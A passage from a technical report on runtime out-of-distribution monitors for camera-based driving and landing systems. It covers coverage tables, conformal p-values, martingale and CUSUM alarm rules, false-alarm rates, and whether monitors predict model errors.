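Covering every pair takes at least 30 combinations, because each combination contains only one of the 30 weather–road pairs. Thirty are enough if the lighting rotates from one combination to the next. A team can therefore report 100% pair coverage while 90 of the 120 combinations have never occurred in its data. Coverage of single values is weaker still, since six drives can include every value and leave 114 combinations empty. For example, if the data contains fog only by day and night only in clear weather, both "fog" and "night" count as covered, although the data has no foggy nights.

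While the car is driving, the monitor compares the current conditions with the table:

1. It determines the weather from the rain sensor, the estimated visibility and an image classifier.
2. It determines the lighting from the time, the position and the camera's exposure setting, and the road type from the map.
3. It looks up how many separate drives the data contain for this combination and for each of its pairs.
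4. If a count is below the required minimum, it flags the conditions as uncovered.

For example, a car might be on an unlit country road at night in fog. The table could show 12 foggy drives on unlit roads, 9 foggy drives on country roads and 40 drives on unlit country roads, but none that combined all three conditions. A rule that checks pairs of conditions would accept this frame, while a rule that checks full combinations would flag it. Checking pairs alone is reasonable only if failures come from at most two conditions acting together. Fog at night on an unlit road may break that assumption, because the car's headlights supply nearly all the light and the fog reflects much of it back.

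A monitor should count training data in drives rather than frames, because a ten-minute drive at 30 frames a second yields 18,000 frames but shows one road in one kind of weather.

The monitor can also look up the wrong cell because it mislabels the current conditions. If it identifies each of the three conditions correctly 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, it looks up the right cell only 86% of the time. Weather and road type change slowly, so averaging over several seconds removes many of these errors, but it does not help if the monitor consistently confuses drizzle and fog.

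A table of conditions is easy to inspect, and when it has a gap, engineers know which drives to record. But it covers only the conditions its designers thought to list. Wildfire smoke has no row and will probably count as fog. A horse on a sunny town street falls into one of the cells with the most data, so it counts as covered. An embedding check could flag either one without a label, but it would not identify the missing condition. The two checks complement each other, and a system can run both.

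### Unfit frames that look covered

An encoder can discard information that reveals a fault. DINO and DINOv2 are trained to give matching embeddings to altered copies of the same image, including recoloured and blurred ones. This helps with recognising objects, but the embedding of a blurred camera image may then be close to those of the sharp training images. DINOv2 had the weakest results on fog and flare in the comparison by Keser and colleagues, which fits this explanation, although they did not test the cause.

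Scaling embeddings to length 1 can have a similar effect. The embeddings (8, 6) and (0.8, 0.6) both become (0.8, 0.6), so if a faint image produces a weaker response in the same direction as a clear one, scaling removes the distance between them. But Sun and colleagues found the scaling important for good results on ordinary OOD images, so leaving it out can make detection of those images worse.

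A frozen camera is harder to detect this way, because it keeps sending a real road image that lies close to the training data in any embedding. Only the sensor-health flags can expose it. The study by Keser and colleagues contains no frozen, noisy or stuck frames, so its results do not show how well general encoders detect sensor faults. Early layers of a network keep more fine detail, and Lee and colleagues found that these layers often separated OOD images better than the last layer did. Injecting faults into normal frames and measuring how far the embeddings move would be an easy test to run before choosing an encoder.

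Bad frames in the training data can also make a monitor treat later faults as covered. If a cloth covered the camera for 1.7 seconds during a recording, the data contain about 50 black frames. With k = 50, every later black frame then has 50 close neighbours and counts as covered, even if there are millions of other frames. A memory bank is even more sensitive. The first stage of the selection continues until every training frame is close to a memory, so a single black frame becomes a memory unless the second stage happens to remove it. So few frames would hardly change a Gaussian fitted to the whole collection.

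Running the sensor-health flags and the soiling detector over the training data before fitting the monitor removes most such frames. If the monitor uses a memory bank, a person can also check the result, because looking through 141 images takes only a few minutes.

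## How do scores for single frames become an alarm?

Every score described so far applies to a single frame. The usefulness of an alarm depends on how rare unfit frames are, but AUROC and FPR95 do not.

### Why most flags are false

A camera that records 30 frames a second produces 108,000 frames an hour. Suppose 1 frame in 10,000 is unfit, and a monitor flags 95% of unfit frames and 5% of fit ones, which would be better than most of the detectors in the previous sections.

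| | Frames per hour | Flags per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Fit | 107,989 | 5,400 |
| Unfit | 11 | 10 |

Only about 1 flag in 530 is correct. For half to be correct, the monitor would have to flag no more than about 1 in 10,000 fit frames while still catching 95% of unfit frames.

A stricter threshold reduces false flags but misses more unfit frames. This trade-off can be steep, as in *TRIM* (2026), a monitor that uses the internal activations of a 3D object detector. Its strongest version had a false alarm rate of 24% when set to catch half of the cases it should, 64% when set to catch 90%, and 76% at 95%. At 99%, every version had a false alarm rate between 92% and 95%, hardly better than flagging everything.

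A rate of 1 unfit frame in 10,000 also doesn't show how these frames are grouped. It could mean a third of a second of glare every hour, or a five-minute fog bank every 830 hours. Engineers therefore need to measure alarms per hour and the time from the start of an event to its alarm, rather than the share of frames judged correctly.

### Requiring several flags in a row

A persistence rule raises an alarm only after a set number of consecutive frames are flagged. At a false-flag rate of 5% per frame, five false flags in a row would have a probability of 0.05⁵, or 1 in 3.2 million, if they were independent from frame to frame. At 30 frames per second, that would be about one false alarm every 30 hours. Five frames take 0.17 seconds, in which a car at 30 m/s travels 5 metres.

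The delay grows quickly if the monitor misses some unfit frames, because every miss restarts the count. A monitor that flags 95% of unfit frames needs 5.8 frames on average to reach five in a row, while one that flags only half of them, perhaps in light fog, needs 62 frames, or about two seconds and 62 metres. A rule that requires seven flags among the last ten frames allows up to three misses, and with independent frames it would raise even fewer false alarms than five in a row.

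But successive frames are not independent. A hedge that reconstructs badly now will still be in view 33 milliseconds later, so false flags come in runs. Suppose the monitor still flags 5% of fit frames, but each false flag has a 90% chance of being followed by another. The average run then lasts ten frames, so the 5,400 false flags an hour form about 540 runs. About 66% of these last at least five frames, so the five-frame rule would raise about 350 false alarms an hour instead of one in 30 hours. Getting back to one in 30 hours would require 93 flags in a row, which would take 3.1 seconds, during which the vehicle would travel 93 metres.

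The 90% is an assumption, but Cai and Koutsoukos (2022) measured the effect in *Real-time out-of-distribution detection in cyber-physical systems with learning-enabled components*, using a simulated camera that ran at 20 frames a second. The correlation between the scores of two frames fell below 0.1 only when the frames were more than nine apart, or almost half a second. The simulated drives lasted only seconds, so slower effects, such as a road that stays wet for an hour, could not show up.

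Persistence rules work best against false flags that flicker. *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (2026) describes a surveillance camera system that confirms a fire only if the detection persists over several frames at roughly the same place. This rule was the main reason its false alarms for fire fell from 52% to 4%. Using eight frames instead of one helped *TRIM* much less, lowering one version's false alarm rate from 83% to 77% when it had to catch 95% of cases. Waiting a few more frames does not remove a false flag caused by the scene, because the flag lasts as long as the scene does.

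### Turning a score into a p-value

A persistence rule treats a frame just above the threshold like one far above it. To keep this information, engineers can convert each score into a conformal p-value, which states how unusual the score is among normal frames:

1. Set aside some normal frames that the scoring network did not train on. These form the calibration set.
2. Score each of them and store the scores.
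3. Score the new frame, and count how many calibration scores are at least as high.
4. Add 1 to this count and divide by the number of calibration scores plus 1.

The added 1 stands for the new frame. Suppose the ten calibration scores are 0.8, 1.0, 1.1, 1.3, 1.4, 1.6, 1.7, 1.9, 2.2 and 3.0.

| Score of new frame | Calibration scores at least as high | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 5 | 6/11 = 0.55 |
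| 2.0 | 2 | 3/11 = 0.27 |
| 4.2 | 0 | 1/11 = 0.09 |
| 40 | 0 | 1/11 = 0.09 |

With ten calibration scores, the p-value cannot fall below 0.09, however strange the frame. A monitor that flags p-values up to 0.05 needs at least 19 calibration scores, and one that flags 1 normal frame in 10,000 needs at least 9,999.

The method works with any score and does not assume that scores follow a bell curve. It requires only that the new frame and the calibration frames are exchangeable, meaning every order of them is equally likely. The new frame's rank among them is then random, so a normal frame gets a p-value of 0.05 or less at most 5% of the time.

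*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes two limits of this guarantee for a robot monitor. The guarantee bounds false alarms but not missed failures, because bounding misses would require examples of failure or assumptions about the OOD cases. It also holds on average over possible calibration sets, not for each one. With 99 independent calibration frames and a limit of 5%, the true false-flag rate has a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points across calibration sets. With 1,999 frames, it is about half a point.

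### Betting against normal frames

A single p-value of 0.05 proves little, since 1 normal frame in 20 has one that low, but many small p-values in succession are strong evidence. A conformal martingale accumulates this evidence in the manner of a bet. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, explain it as a gambler who starts with a capital of 1 and bets on each new p-value. One common bet multiplies the capital by

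ε × p^(ε − 1)

where ε is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how boldly to bet on small p-values. With ε = 0.5, the factor is 0.5/√p. It exceeds 1 if p is below 0.25, and over evenly spread p-values it averages exactly 1, so the game is fair as long as the frames are normal.

| Frame | p-value | Factor | Capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.91 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
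| 4 | 0.01 | 5 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 5 | 8.2 |
| 6 | 0.01 | 5 | 41 |
| 7 | 0.01 | 5 | 206 |

In a fair game, the probability that the capital ever reaches c times its starting value is at most 1/c. If the alarm sounds when the capital reaches 100 times its starting value, the probability of a false alarm is therefore at most 1% over a drive of any length. In the table, the alarm sounds at frame 7, the fourth strange frame.

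A p-value tests whether one observation looks odd, whereas a martingale tests whether the stream of data has changed, according to *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026), which presents a software package for these methods.

The method takes longer to detect a fault the longer the system has run normally. Although the factor averages 1, a typical normal frame shrinks the capital by about 18%, because rare large gains balance many small losses. After an hour of normal driving, the capital is so small that it would take about seven minutes of frames with a p-value of 0.01 to raise it to 100. With this bet, the delay is always about 12% of the time already driven. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026) prove in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* that the standard method can have delays that grow in proportion to the time before the change. They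 instead start a new martingale at every frame and combine them all, so that one of them always begins close to the change. In a simulation, this shortened the delay by a factor of about 350 when the change came late.

### The CUSUM rule in the Vanderbilt tests

An older way to limit the memory is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM. It adds up the evidence but never lets the total fall below zero:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + mₜ − δ)

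Here mₜ is the evidence from frame t, and δ is an allowance that normal frames should not exceed on average. The monitor raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold τ, and then resets S to zero. With δ = 6 and τ = 20, a single spike drains away, while a lasting change raises the alarm:

| Frame | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence m | 1 | 2 | 8 | 3 | 14 | 15 | 16 |
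| Total S | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 8 | 17 | 27 |

Cai and Koutsoukos built two detectors from these parts. The first uses a variational autoencoder to reconstruct each frame several times, with random variation, and computes a p-value from each reconstruction error. A martingale combines these p-values into one measure of evidence for the frame, and CUSUM adds up the logarithm of that measure over time. The second uses deep support vector data description (SVDD), which trains a network to map normal frames close to a fixed centre. It scores each frame by its squared distance from the centre and computes the martingale over a sliding window of the last 10 to 20 frames. Both detectors average the martingale over all values of ε between 0 and 1, so ε doesn't have to be chosen.

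Researchers tested the detectors on an emergency braking system in the CARLA simulator. A car approached a stopped car from about 100 m away at 90 to 100 km/h, while a neural network estimated the distance from camera images. The network's training images contained little or no rain. In 92 of 200 runs, the rain grew heavier than any in those images. The researchers also tried using a saliency map to weight each pixel by its influence on the distance estimate.

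| Detector | False alarms in 108 normal runs | Average delay in frames | Average delay in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 0–2 | 17.6–19.8 | 0.9–1.0 |
| Autoencoder with saliency map | 0–1 | 21.1–24.0 | 1.1–1.2 |
| SVDD | 0–2 | 12.0–17.8 | 0.6–0.9 |
| SVDD with saliency map | 0–2 | 13.3–18.1 | 0.7–0.9 |

The ranges cover several settings of the window and thresholds, and no setting in the table missed a rainy run. The delay is given as below 20 frames for all four detectors in the paper's text, but the paper's results for the autoencoder with a saliency map are all above 20. At 100 km/h, the car travels 17 to 33 m during these delays. Part of the delay is harmless because the rain increased gradually and barely affected the distance estimate at first.

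The false alarm figures are weaker evidence than they look. Cai and Koutsoukos searched for thresholds that gave short delays and few false alarms, apparently using the same runs they report. A typical normal run took about 7 seconds, so 108 of them total less than 13 minutes of driving. Zero false alarms in that time is still consistent, at the usual 95% level, with a true rate of one every four minutes.

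On recorded drives from Ford, the detectors raised no false alarm in 50 normal episodes of 20 seconds and missed at most one of 50 abnormal ones. The average delays were 10 to 16 frames, fewer than in the simulator, but this camera recorded only 7 frames a second, so the delays lasted 1.4 to 2.3 seconds. The change was also large, from a cloudy motorway to sunny residential streets. The detectors also raised an alarm in all 105 simulated runs with misleading lines painted on the road, the attack described in the previous section.

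These results date from 2022. The memory-bank monitor from the previous section has since done at least as well in rain as the autoencoder detector.

### What happens when frames are not exchangeable

Frames from one drive are not exchangeable with a calibration set drawn from many drives, because each frame resembles the last. Suppose a normal but slightly unusual street gives every frame a p-value of 0.05, and the car spends ten frames there. With ε = 0.5, each frame multiplies the capital by 2.24, and ten of them multiply it by 3,125. In a fair game, this should happen at most once in 3,125 attempts, but here it happens on 1 street in 20 because the martingale counts the same evidence ten times.

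Koutsoukos acknowledges in *Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* that on such inputs the martingale keeps growing even for normal frames. The Vanderbilt detector therefore uses a short sliding window, in which successive frames differ mainly by noise. The window limits this growth but does not restore the guarantee, because its frames all share one scene. The bound of 1/c no longer applies, so the thresholds have to come from tests.

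The memory-bank monitor uses a different combination, the harmonic mean of the n p-values in a window:

p = n / (1/p₁ + 1/p₂ + … + 1/pₙ)

The monitor compares the harmonic mean of the p-values in a window with a critical value computed for the desired false alarm rate. Ten p-values of 0.05 have a harmonic mean of 0.05, so ten such frames count no more than one. The method stays at least approximately valid when the p-values depend on each other, but it gains little from a long run of moderately strange frames. The false alarm limit applies to each window rather than each hour. One of the monitor's tests set it at 1 window in 2,000, which would allow 54 falsely flagged windows an hour at 30 frames a second with one window per frame.

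Research from 2025 and 2026 has mostly relaxed the independence assumption without removing it. The faster method of Bhattacharyya and Ramdas still requires independent observations, so its guarantees do not cover video. *Conformal changepoint localization* (2026), which estimates when a change happened, can handle data in which observations more than a fixed number of steps apart are independent. Beyond that case, exact guarantees are generally impossible without a model of the data, so engineers have to accept approximate ones.

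*Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (Guo and Su, 2026) presents a detector that monitors the errors of software that predicts where other road users will go. In normal driving, these errors switch between a low and a high level, and each level can last for several steps. To account for this dependence between successive errors, the detector records how pairs of them are distributed in normal driving, compares each new block of errors with this record, and feeds the difference into a CUSUM rule. Routine switching is already part of the record, so it should not raise the CUSUM total.

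On three real driving datasets, this detector reached an AUROC of 0.93 on motorways, 0.89 in mixed city traffic and 0.84 in dense, unstructured traffic. A CUSUM rule that assumed a single bell curve reached 0.82, 0.76 and 0.69, and the simplest method, which judged each error separately, reached 0.71, 0.64 and 0.58. The idea might also work for frame scores, which have calm and busy periods too, but Guo and Su did not test this. Prediction errors also become known only after the other road users have moved.

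*WATCH*, by Prinster and colleagues, is designed to avoid alarms about harmless changes. In the paper's example, software that estimates the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, starts to receive younger patients. An ordinary martingale raises an alarm, although the software is accurate for young patients. *WATCH* reweights the calibration data to match the new mix of patients and raises an alarm only if the change is too large for this correction or if the relation between patient and outcome has changed. However, it needs the true outcomes, which a hospital eventually has but which are seldom available for a car on the road.

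### Choosing the threshold and keeping it valid

Engineers can start from the number of false alarms they will tolerate. The average run length is the average number of frames until the first false alarm, so one per 100 hours corresponds to 10.8 million frames. For the best possible detectors, Bhattacharyya and Ramdas show that the delay is roughly

delay ≈ ln(average run length) / KL

where KL measures how different the scores become after the change. If the scores follow a bell curve and rise by 1.2 standard deviations, KL is 0.72. The delay is then about 16 frames for one false alarm an hour and 22 frames for one in 100 hours, so a hundredfold reduction costs only 6 more frames. This bargain depends on independent frames. If new independent evidence arrives only every half second, 22 pieces of it take 11 seconds, and a car at 30 m/s travels 330 m.

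The average run length can also mislead, because a detector that often raises early false alarms can still have a long average if its other runs are very long. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas therefore add a limit on the probability of early false alarms. Under this limit, a detector with an average run length of 100 hours has at most a 1% chance of a false alarm in the first hour.

With real video, engineers have to check the false alarm rate on continuous normal drives that were not used to set the threshold. They need about 300 hours without a false alarm to show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is at most one per 100 hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive an hour a day would have about ten false alarms a day.

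One threshold may not suit a whole journey. *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (Guo and Su, 2025) describes a trip from a busy city centre to an airport, on which normal prediction errors are high at first and low later. A threshold that suits the city would miss changes on the motorway. Guo and Su's detector uses each error to estimate whether the car is in a period of high or low error, and adjusts the threshold accordingly. They found that the number of road users and their speeds did not reveal these periods. For camera scores, some causes of shifts in the normal level should be easier to identify, since a map can show when the car is on a forest road and a clock can show when it is night.

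Thresholds also go out of date. A software update may change the denoiser, the lens may become scratched, or the manufacturer may start selling the car in a snowier country. If normal scores follow a bell curve and rise by half a standard deviation, a threshold that flagged 5% of fit frames will flag 12.6%, or 13,600 an hour instead of 5,400. If scores fall instead, the monitor will flag fewer frames, and people may not notice that it has become less sensitive.

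Updating the calibration set automatically with recent frames would keep the false-flag rate steady, but the monitor would also stop flagging a slowly failing sensor. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas describe a related limit in detectors that compare each observation with all the data so far. If the change happened early, the data from before it eventually become a negligible share of the total, and the changed data become the norm. It is safer to keep the calibration set fixed in the car and replace it only with frames that engineers have reviewed. Engineers can tell that a replacement is due when the fleet's p-values in normal driving are no longer spread evenly between 0 and 1.

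### Time and computing power

At 30 frames a second, a monitor that checks every frame has 33 milliseconds for each, and it usually shares the processor with the perception model. Cai and Koutsoukos measured median times on a desktop computer with an Nvidia RTX 2080 graphics card.

| Computation for one frame | Milliseconds |
|---|---|
| Distance-estimating network that the monitor protects | 3.9 |
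| SVDD detector | 2.3–2.4 |
| Autoencoder detector, 5 reconstructions | 15.5 |
| Autoencoder detector, 10 reconstructions | 31.4 |
| Autoencoder detector, 20 reconstructions | 64.7 |
| Comparison of pixels with 8,160 stored images | 2,098 |

They conclude that their detectors run in real time, but the version with 20 reconstructions takes longer than the 50 milliseconds between frames in their simulation. With 10 reconstructions, the monitor takes eight times as long as the network it protects. The time grows in proportion to the number of reconstructions, which suggests that the software made them one after another, so running them in parallel might help. A car's computer has less power to spare than a desktop, and its cameras produce larger images than the 224×224-pixel images used here.

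A learned monitor can skip some frames because successive frames contain nearly the same evidence. At 30 frames per second, scoring every third frame leaves 100 milliseconds to score each one and delays the start of detection by at most 67 milliseconds, in which a vehicle at 30 m/s travels 2 metres. A persistence rule must then count only scored frames, so five flags in a row would take 0.5 seconds instead of 0.17. The sensor-health flags should still run on every frame, since a counter or timer takes almost no computation and a single dropped frame may fall between two scored ones.

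## Will the model fail on the frames that a monitor flags?

An alarm rule can only be as useful as the flags it combines. Most scores in this report measure whether a frame is unfamiliar, but the driver cares whether the model misreads it. A frame can be familiar or unfamiliar, and the model can read it correctly or misread it, which gives four groups.

| | Model reads the frame correctly | Model misreads the frame |
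|---|---|---|
| Frame resembles the training data | A clear motorway by day, with every car marked | An ordinary street, where the model misses a pedestrian in a dark coat in front of a dark shop window |
| Frame does not resemble the training data | The first snowfall, in which the model still marks every car | An overturned lorry across the lane, whose pale roof the model takes for sky |

A perfect detector of unfamiliar frames flags the bottom row, while a perfect detector of errors flags the right-hand column. The first detector therefore flags the snow, which the model handles correctly, but not the pedestrian, which the model gets wrong.

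### Judging a monitor by the model's errors

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that engineers should judge monitors by the right-hand column. They define the scope of a model f as the set of inputs it gets right:

D_f = { x : f(x) = Ω(x) }

A model's scope is the set of inputs x for which its output matches the correct answer, Ω(x). Any input outside this set is out-of-model-scope. The scope therefore changes whenever engineers retrain the model.

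They argue, in part, that nobody can say exactly where "out-of-distribution" begins. When they brightened the CIFAR-10 test photographs in three steps, a network's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, 55.2% and then 37.9%. Any of the three steps could serve as the boundary, but counting the network's errors requires only correct labels and no choice of boundary.

They then tested how many errors a perfect OOD detector would catch, which they could simulate because they knew which images were OOD. They paired each of three collections of normal images with nine sets of OOD images, which contained unknown classes, altered brightness or sharpness, or adversarial noise. Testing two networks on each pairing gave 54 scenarios. Even on unknown classes, the detector's median recall of the network's errors was below 0.93, so it missed more than 7% of them in at least half of those scenarios. It did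 worse on altered images and adversarial noise, where it also rejected many images that the network had classified correctly.

The 0.93 depends on the share of test images that are OOD. Suppose a network misreads 6.3% of normal images and all images of unknown classes. With 10,000 of each, it makes 10,630 errors, and a perfect OOD detector catches 94% of them. If only 100 images in 10,000 show an unknown class, the network makes about 724 errors and the detector catches 14% of them. OOD frames are usually much rarer on the road than in a benchmark, so most errors on the road may come from familiar frames.

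Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors, all of which use the network's activations or outputs. The ranking depended on whether the monitors were judged on detecting OOD inputs or on catching the network's errors. Outside-the-Box, which draws boxes around the activations from training and rejects inputs whose activations fall outside them, caught the most errors, but the OOD results did not show this. The comparison did not include input monitors, though the result for the perfect detector applies to them too.

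The network misread 127 of its 50,000 training images, and a monitor fitted to all 50,000 treats those 127 as safe. Leaving such images out raised the average recall of Outside-the-Box from 0.75 to 0.77, while precision stayed at about 0.68. Engineers could also remove misread frames from a memory bank, but they would have to rebuild it for every new model.

*Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to choose thresholds, uses the same standard, under which a good monitor rejects wrong predictions and accepts correct ones, whether or not the input is familiar.

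### Three monitors for a landing aircraft

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, put both aims into one framework and tested it on a system that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They built three monitors:

- The domain monitor checks the aircraft's position and attitude against the specified landing approach, for example a distance of 0.08 to 3 nautical miles and a roll of at most 10 degrees.
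- The input monitor measures each image's brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges, and rejects the image if any of these is extreme compared with the training images.
- The activation monitor compares values from the network's last layer with those from correct detections in training.

The runway detector, a small network called YOLOv5-n, was trained on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways. An image counted as misread if the network missed the runway or marked one in the wrong place. The study reports the share of images that the monitor correctly rejects (safety gain), the share of misread images it lets through (residual hazard) and the share of correctly read images it rejects (availability cost). The last column below, calculated from these figures, shows the network's error rate on the images the monitor accepts.

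| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Errors among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2% | 0 | 20.2% |
| Domain | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Input | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Activation | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together the three monitors removed 48% of the errors, and Dario and colleagues conclude that they complement each other. But the monitors also rejected 41% of all images, and rejecting that many at random would have removed about 41% of the errors. The input monitor did hardly better than random rejection. The network had misread 21.5% of the images this monitor rejected and 19.9% of those it accepted, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

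Dario and colleagues then altered the test images in five ways, at three strengths each. Position and attitude stayed the same, so they left out the domain monitor. The table shows five of the results, as shares of all images.

| Test images | Misread | Input monitor: misread / correct images rejected | Activation monitor: misread / correct images rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 20.2% | 4.1% / 15.0% | 4.0% / 6.6% |
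| Strongest fog | 29.3% | 28.1% / 66.6% | 8.0% / 9.0% |
| Medium frosted blur | 38.6% | 6.0% / 13.4% | 6.2% / 10.8% |
| Lightest noise | 31.9% | 31.9% / 67.9% | 3.9% / 11.4% |
| Strongest noise | 81.6% | 81.6% / 18.4% | 4.7% / 8.5% |

In the strongest fog, the input monitor let through almost no errors, but it rejected 95% of the images, and the network was correct on most of those. With medium frosted blur, the monitor did worse than rejecting images at random, because the network was wrong on 31% of the rejected images but on 38.6% of all images.

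Dario and colleagues consider a high rejection rate acceptable for corrupted images because these are rare in practice. That reasoning does not apply to the 15% loss of availability on unaltered images, and they acknowledge that the monitors leave too little availability for safety-critical use. The input monitor was deliberately simple, and a learned embedding might predict errors better. They tested only synthetic images and one small network, and they required a closer match between predicted and true runway than is usual, which raises the number of errors.

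### The case for a monitor that ignores the model

The last row of the table also supports the opposite argument. Under the strongest noise, the network misread 81.6% of the images, but the activation monitor caught only a small part of these errors, equal to 4.7% of all images, because it depends on the same network that the noise disrupts. The input monitor rejected every image because its four measurements do not pass through the network.

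A monitor that is independent of the model is also easier to check. Engineers can test a rule such as "reject images above this brightness" without running the model. Dario and colleagues note that rule-based domain monitors can be verified and certified. They add that an anomaly in the activations is harder to trace to a cause, because it could mean that the frame was unfamiliar or that the network misinterpreted a familiar one.

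Another objection to counting errors is that a correct answer may be luck. Suppose a model reports an empty road whenever the camera sends a black frame. If the road happens to be empty, a test based on errors would count the black frame as in scope and penalise a monitor for rejecting it. In Ceccarelli and Secci's experiment, simulated cars completed straight routes with black images through this kind of luck. Hodge and colleagues point out that the safety case does not cover such answers outside the ODD.

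A good record on a few unfamiliar frames is weak evidence too. If a model reads 20 independent snowy frames correctly, its true error rate in snow could still be as high as 14% at the 95% confidence level.

Guérin and colleagues mention a definition that partly avoids the problem of luck: a set of images is OOD if the model's accuracy on the set falls below a chosen limit. Black frames would then count as unfit as a group, provided the test includes some taken with a car in front of the camera, and snow would count as fit if the model was right on enough snowy frames. Guérin and colleagues do not adopt this definition for monitors because it doesn't apply to single frames, but engineers could still use it to decide which conditions a monitor should reject.

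Errors also differ in their consequences. If a model labels a horse as a cow, a car that brakes for both is no less safe. For a vehicle, counting the errors that would change its behaviour is more useful than counting every error.

The frames that a monitor flags as unfamiliar overlap with those on which the model fails. Keser and colleagues, for example, found that segmentation accuracy rose as they discarded the least familiar images. The amount of overlap depends on the model, the camera and the conditions, so engineers have to measure it for each system.

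### Distance and confidence are not unfamiliarity either

Even if monitors should detect unfamiliar frames, many detectors measure something else. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) examines distance and confidence scores computed from a classifier, neither of which directly measures whether an image comes from a different source.

In one experiment, a network trained to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks was shown dogs. Telling a cat from a truck does not require the features that separate cats from dogs, so the network had not learned them. Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance.

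More training data helps only slowly. To estimate the best possible result, Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the features of both normal and OOD images, which no deployed monitor could do. Even with the largest encoder they tested, a version of DINOv2 trained on internet-scale data, the classifier's AUROC was below 0.95 on a difficult collection. They treat the remaining error as one that no method using those features can remove. A more flexible classifier might remove some of it, but the test shows that a coverage check is limited by its encoder.

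Confidence scores can be low on normal photographs that contain several objects, because the classifier is rightly unsure which label to give. The scores separated these photographs from OOD images with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Across 14 networks, the average FPR95 of the confidence scores was more than 60%.

A network with an added "anything else" class can still miss unfamiliar objects that don't resemble the examples used to train that class. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It put bottles and cans in that class, because they resemble cups, but not hamsters and mice, which resemble porcupines. A road monitor that had learned the class from cardboard boxes and tyres might similarly miss a deer.

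Another remedy, outlier exposure, trains the network to give uncertain answers on a collection of unfamiliar images. It improved the detection of most unknown classes, but it lowered the network's accuracy on familiar objects under changed conditions by more than 10%. This can make it counterproductive for fog or night, since training on foggy images restored nearly all of the performance lost in fog in the *FogDrive* experiment. Li and colleagues recommend deciding first whether the model should cope with a change or a monitor should detect it.

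### Why no detector is best for every unfit frame

Density scores do not need a classifier, but they do not measure the probability that a frame is OOD, which is what the monitor needs. By Bayes' rule, that probability rises with q(x)/p(x), where p is the density of normal frames and q is the density of OOD frames. A model of normal frames estimates only p.

Li and colleagues illustrate this with an example in which each input is a single number instead of an image. Normal readings follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. One detector uses the exact density, so it treats readings far from 0 as abnormal. The other treats higher readings as more abnormal, as a badly wrong density model with a mean far below 0 would. The table shows the AUROC for three kinds of unfit reading.

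| Detector | Bell curve around +2 | Bell curve around −2 | Always exactly 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact density | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0 |
| Higher means more abnormal | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.50 |

The wrong density model detects unfit readings better than the exact one when those readings are high, but it fails when they are low. The exact model does better on low readings but ranks a sensor stuck at 0 as perfectly normal. It isn't possible to tell from the normal data which of these faults will occur.

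Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) prove in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* that practically any score that judges one frame at a time fails on some kind of out-of-distribution frame. The score cannot separate those frames from normal ones better than guessing, even if engineers know the distribution of normal frames exactly.

A monitor's score reduces millions of pixel values to one number, so many different frames share the same score. If a monitor measures mean brightness, a fault that replaces every frame with a uniform grey one of the same mean brightness leaves the scores unchanged. A monitor that flags 5% of normal frames then flags 5% of the grey ones, and its AUROC is 0.5. An edge count would catch this fault but miss others, such as one that moves every edge. People can also deliberately alter inputs to pass a particular monitor.

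Zhang and colleagues conclude that researchers must specify which OOD frames matter before they compare detectors. Each of the sensor-health flags targets a known fault, so the choice of frames is explicit. With a learned score, that choice is implicit in the network, encoder or reference model.

If normal and unfit frames can look identical, as with a frozen camera, no score computed from a single frame can always tell them apart.

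In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) ask whether more training data would help. They call OOD detection learnable if some procedure, given only normal data, approaches the best achievable result as the data grow, whichever OOD data appear later. They prove that it is not learnable when normal and OOD data may overlap, and in some cases even when they cannot. It becomes learnable under extra conditions, for example when OOD images clearly differ from normal ones in both content and style. They therefore advise against expecting one algorithm to work everywhere.

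*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) reaches a more optimistic conclusion. It confirms that OOD detection can be unlearnable even when normal and OOD data don't overlap, but shows that it is learnable when there is a gap between them. If every OOD frame lies at least a distance τ from every possible normal frame, a monitor can accept frames that lie less than τ from some training frame and reject the rest. This is close to the neighbour-distance check, with the gap as the threshold.

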